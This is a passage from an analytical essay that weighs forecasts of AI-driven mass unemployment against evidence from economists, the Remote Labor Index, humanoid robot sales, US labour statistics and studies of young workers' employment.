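Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things they value partly because a human provides them. He calls this the relational sector and includes in it teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, crafts and the arts.

His main evidence is how spending changes as people get richer. When farming became more productive, people bought manufactured goods and then services, not just more food. Imas cites research attributing more than 75% of such shifts to higher incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Rich households today also spend disproportionately on eating out, entertainment and education.

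He and a colleague, Graelin Mandel, also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. When a print was the only copy, bidders paid 44% more for it if it was human-made but only 21% more if it was AI-made. This suggests that people see AI work as something anyone could reproduce, although a finding about art prints may not apply to nursing.

Yampolskiy thinks this market is tiny. Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in its main categories, or close to 30% of the labour force, while Yampolskiy's figure leaves 1% employed. But Imas's count includes everyone who works in those fields, whether or not customers would pay extra to keep them. Patients may want a human nurse, for example, but few care who enters their insurance details. On Patel's podcast, Imas said nobody has the data to tell which jobs are relational, and that his story fails if the preference for humans is too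 weak or applies to too few jobs.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if a machine were good enough. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch.

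Trammell objects that technology also creates new things to buy. A Mongolian in 1400, asked what people would want once horses, yurts and yogurt were plentiful, might have guessed that they would spend all their money on singers. People became vastly richer and still spend almost nothing on singers, because they can now buy cars, medicines and computers. AI may produce new goods faster than people grow tired of the old ones.

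Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall. He claims only that it won't fall to zero and that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge.

### Where 99% sits among the forecasts

Most economists expect nothing like 99% unemployment. Transformer reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise unemployment by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. According to Lichtenberg, surveys show that most economists expect modest departures from past trends but accept that faster progress could bring severe disruption. On Patel's podcast, Imas said a newer review of economists' forecasts, by Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh, showed "a ton of disagreement in every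 single direction".

Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years is therefore already far outside the mainstream. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to it on X, "Dario is wrong." LeCun says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* that technology has displaced particular professions but never caused long-term mass unemployment, and that AI is no different. He advised people to ignore AI leaders on this subject, himself included, and listen to economists such as Acemoglu and David Autor.

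This is sensible advice, but the economists don't all share LeCun's certainty. Imas notes in his essay that Autor and a colleague, Neil Thompson, have considered whether AI could make human expertise worthless. The "never before" argument also depends on AI being comparable to earlier machines, which Amodei disputes.

In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) described this in Fortune as a rebuttal of Amodei. It is only a partial one, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030.

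The economist Nouriel Roubini comes closer to Yampolskiy's 99% figure. According to BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026), he said in November 2026 that American unemployment could reach 80% by 2050 if AI causes a productivity boom. In that case, he expects annual growth to rise from 2% to 10%, and he wants a universal basic income to share the gains.

The closest match to Yampolskiy's forecast comes from Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic. In an interview with the nonprofit Palisade Research that November, Lin said it was very likely that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) reports that he expects AI to match or beat the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027, and that this was his personal forecast, not the company's. Lin expects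 people to lose their current jobs and move briefly to other occupations before becoming unemployable. He said this wouldn't happen overnight, because companies would first have to build billions of robots.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, nevertheless wrote that Lin expected the loss of all jobs within "mere months". Lin gave a date for the AI but not for the job losses. A year earlier, Yampolskiy's forecast had also been reported without the distinction between when the AI would arrive and when jobs would be lost.

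| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in Transformer | Unemployment up by about half a point | While workers adjust |
| Amodei, in Transformer | 10–20% unemployment | Between 2026 and 2030 |
| Metaculus, median | 39.7% of American adults in work | Five years after AGI |
| Roubini, in BigGo Finance | Up to 80% unemployment, if productivity booms | 2050 |
| Lin, in Free Press Journal | Nearly everyone unemployable | Some time after 2027 |
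| Yampolskiy | 99% unemployment, if employers use machines to the full | Capability by about 2030 |

People on both sides have a financial interest. Wilkins points out that Lin spoke days before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, and that its employees receive part of their pay in shares. Frightening claims about a product can make it sound powerful, and Amodei has the same interest on a larger scale. But Lin also called for AI companies to slow their research to a quarter of its current pace, which someone promoting a share sale would be unlikely to do. On the other side, Andreessen Horowitz profits if the public stays calm, and Imas, who expects people to keep a substantial role, is now Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show which forecast is right.

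Unemployment could also be disastrous at a rate far below 99%. Klein thinks mass unemployment is unlikely, but suggests that losing 8 million jobs, about 5% of the American labour force, might be harder to handle than losing 80 million, because governments would feel less pressure to act. Competition from China eliminated around 2 million American jobs by the estimates he cites, and the government did very little for the places that lost them.

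## AI, robots and jobs since the interview

AI has become far better at computer work in the fifteen months since Yampolskiy's forecast. Humanoid robots still do very little paid work, and American unemployment is slightly lower than it was a year ago.

### Paid work on a computer

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a test of the "drop-in employee". It measures how often AI can complete a real freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues got most of the projects by buying past work from freelancers, along with the instructions and files (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The 240 projects range from architecture and product design to video games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and human judges compare its work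 with the professional's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which the judges think its work is at least as good.

In October 2025, a few weeks after the interview, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. That score is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's statement that existing models could already replace 60% of jobs. Projects aren't the same as jobs, but these should have been easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, since they are done entirely on a computer and come with written instructions.

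The score then rose quickly. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder, nearly four times the previous best of 4.17%. Better models were one reason. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions another, "stronger agent scaffolding", the software that helps a model work through a long task. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

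In October 2025 the best agent succeeded about once for every 39 failures. Thirteen months later the ratio of successes to failures was 27 times higher. If the ratio keeps growing at that rate, the success rate will pass 90% around September 2027, in the year Yampolskiy predicted for AGI. This is a crude extrapolation from very few data points, but on this measure his date looks more plausible than it did when he gave it.

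Even a score of 90% wouldn't mean that AI could do 90% of office jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people, and work such as search-engine optimisation, where the results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and similar tests are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. An employee often has to find out what the task is before starting it. At 41%, an employer who gave every project to the AI would still need somebody to find and redo the 59% that weren't good enough.

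Yampolskiy also pointed to mathematics, where language models had gone in about three years from struggling with basic algebra to helping with proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It said they had also taken 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous statement about whole numbers, in a form that a computer can check.

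Yet in the same month, Anthropic's best public model failed on most of the freelance projects. One likely reason is that a computer can check each step of a proof, so an AI can keep trying until the proof works, but nobody has a program that can tell whether a client will like a product design. Mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to do other jobs.

### Humanoid robots

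Robots are already common in factories, as Euronews reports in *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). But most of them are arms that repeat a programmed task in one place, and Yampolskiy's argument depends on machines that can walk into a workplace and take over a person's job.

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026). The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, which took the year's total above 38,000. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, which reports Counterpoint's figures, attributes most of the third-quarter growth to theme parks, shops and public venues.

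Few humanoid robots do work that a person would otherwise do. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 were installed in 2025 and that only a few thousand are actually working. Most of the others were for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). A robot that performs a tea ceremony at a Chinese theme park may well be profitable, but it isn't filling a person's job, since visitors come to see it because it is a robot.

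Agility Robotics, whose robot Digit carries boxes in warehouses, went public in New York in November 2026. In the first half of that year it sold no robots and took in $174,362. Its main customer had three of its machines. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027, though the buyer is a related party.

That order works out to $300,000 a robot, perhaps including software and maintenance. Chinese robots are much cheaper. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids. Even if all the revenue came from those robots, they brought in only about $31,000 each.

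An American private-sector worker earns about $68,000 a year, based on the average hourly pay and working week in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Agility robot costs more than four years of that pay, and the AgiBot robot less than six months. If a $31,000 machine could do a warehouse worker's whole job, warehouses would be buying as many as they could get. So many robots go to theme parks instead, which suggests that the main obstacle is their limited ability rather than their price.

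Building a billion robots in five years would also require making 200 million a year. If the fourth quarter matches the third, manufacturers will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, around 2.7 times Zhou's figure for 2025. Output would reach 200 million a year in 2038 if it doubled every year, or in 2035 if it kept growing 2.7-fold a year. Yampolskiy's claim was about what robots will be *able* to do by 2030, and a breakthrough in software could still make him right about that. But even then, it would take several more years to build enough robots to take over most physical work.

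### The official job figures

The American unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, even though fewer people had jobs.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 274.6 million | 275.8 million | +1.2 million |
| Employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million | −0.1 million |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million | −0.9 million |
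| Labour force | 171.5 million | 170.5 million | −1.0 million |
| Outside the labour force | 103.1 million | 105.3 million | +2.2 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% | −0.5 points |
| Employment-population ratio | 59.6% | 59.3% | −0.3 points |

The unemployment rate also falls when people stop looking for work. If labour force participation had stayed at its level of a year earlier, and all the extra people had been looking for work, the rate would have been about 5.0%. The employment-population ratio is again the better guide, and it fell slightly.

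There is little sign that AI drove people out of the labour force. Only 328,000 people had given up looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them, and that number fell by 120,000 in November. The employment-population ratio has barely changed since January, so nearly all the decline came before most of the year's progress in AI. Retirement probably explains part of the decline.

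A separate survey of employers had weaker results. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But a loss of 6,000 is close to zero in a country with more than 160 million workers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found little or no change in any major industry.

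### How fast jobs would have to disappear

With today's labour force, 99% unemployment would leave about 1.7 million Americans in work. To reach that rate by September 2030, five years after the interview, the country would have to lose about 162 million jobs in 46 months, or 3.5 million a month. In the slump that followed the 2008 financial crisis, it lost nearly 9 million jobs in about two years, a loss that would take ten or eleven weeks at 3.5 million a month.

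Jobs can disappear even faster than that. The United States lost about 20 million in April 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses, but many of those workers were working again within months. Yampolskiy's scenario would require huge losses every month for nearly four years, with almost no rehiring.

The gradual version of his forecast is harder to test. If unemployment were rising in a straight line from 4% to 99% over twenty years, it would already be about 9.5%. The actual rate is less than half that, which rules out only a straight-line rise.

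### Young workers

AI could be affecting some workers without changing the national figures. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or speed up.

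They found no widespread loss of jobs. Even in the most exposed group of occupations, total employment grew by about 4% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 6% across the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups by June 2026, while it had grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

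Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, not by firing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the decline.

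There are several other possible explanations:

- **Interest rates.** They rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and Google economists blamed them for the decline, according to Fortune (2026). But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. Adjusting for this hardly changes the result.
- **The technology slump.** Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations.
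- **Remote work.** Firms may be reluctant to train beginners whom they rarely see. Other researchers, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't find this in the payroll data.
- **Education.** Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates at least halves the estimated gap.

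The education result is the hardest to interpret. If graduates are struggling because AI can do what they learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. If they are struggling because they learned less during the pandemic, the adjustment is right and the unadjusted figure is too high.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. In ADP's payroll data, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 13% behind those in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. A large Census Bureau survey puts the gap at 2% for the same period, and the true figure could be zero. ADP's clients tend to be bigger firms, which may partly explain the difference.

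Two studies of graduates seem to disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in unemployment from June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

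Both could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so it could miss a problem limited to certain subjects. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed, so the unemployment rate wouldn't show that problem.

Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI also weakened in Britain, beginning in 2022, according to research reported by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The French Treasury sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. It also warns that some companies blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons, so companies' explanations aren't very reliable evidence.

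### The view from inside Anthropic

McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment hadn't risen any faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few such tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory predicted in July that AI wouldn't noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

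McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", meaning that it is very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. He found no occupation on the US Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task. People still have to direct the system and catch its mistakes, and those who know the subject get better results from it.

This is good evidence that AI can't yet fully replace an employee, but a machine doesn't have to do every task in a job to reduce the number of workers. If AI did half the work of a ten-person team, and the total amount of work didn't grow, the firm could manage with five people.

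McCrory's unemployment comparison also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics assign unemployed people to an occupation based on their last job. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, much of the damage won't appear in his comparison. McCrory acknowledges that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has weakened. He also accepts that AI which improves itself could eventually change the situation completely.

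### A calm 2026 and a forecast for 2030

The job figures show little disruption, as one would expect if Yampolskiy is wrong, but also if he is right about what AI can do and employers are slow to use it. Transformer wrote that the data fit either a normal technological transition or "the early stages of something far more disruptive". In some of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise before they collapse.

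Adoption figures don't settle the question either. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France, the French central bank, report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026, mainly in support functions. These firms expected only a moderately negative effect on jobs over the next three years. Many employers therefore have the technology but haven't reorganised much around it. It may not be good enough yet, or reorganising may take time.

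A rapid change could also be too small to see at first. Suppose AI had eliminated 0.5% of American jobs, about 800,000, by November 2026, and the total doubled every six months. Nearly every job would be gone by September 2030. But the first 800,000 losses would be easy to miss, because the number of unemployed people changed by more than that over the past year.

Nothing in the data suggests that kind of doubling, however. The clearest sign of a possible AI effect, the gap for young workers in exposed jobs, grew from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June 2026. If it kept widening at that pace, it would be under 40% in September 2030, and that age group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the payroll sample.
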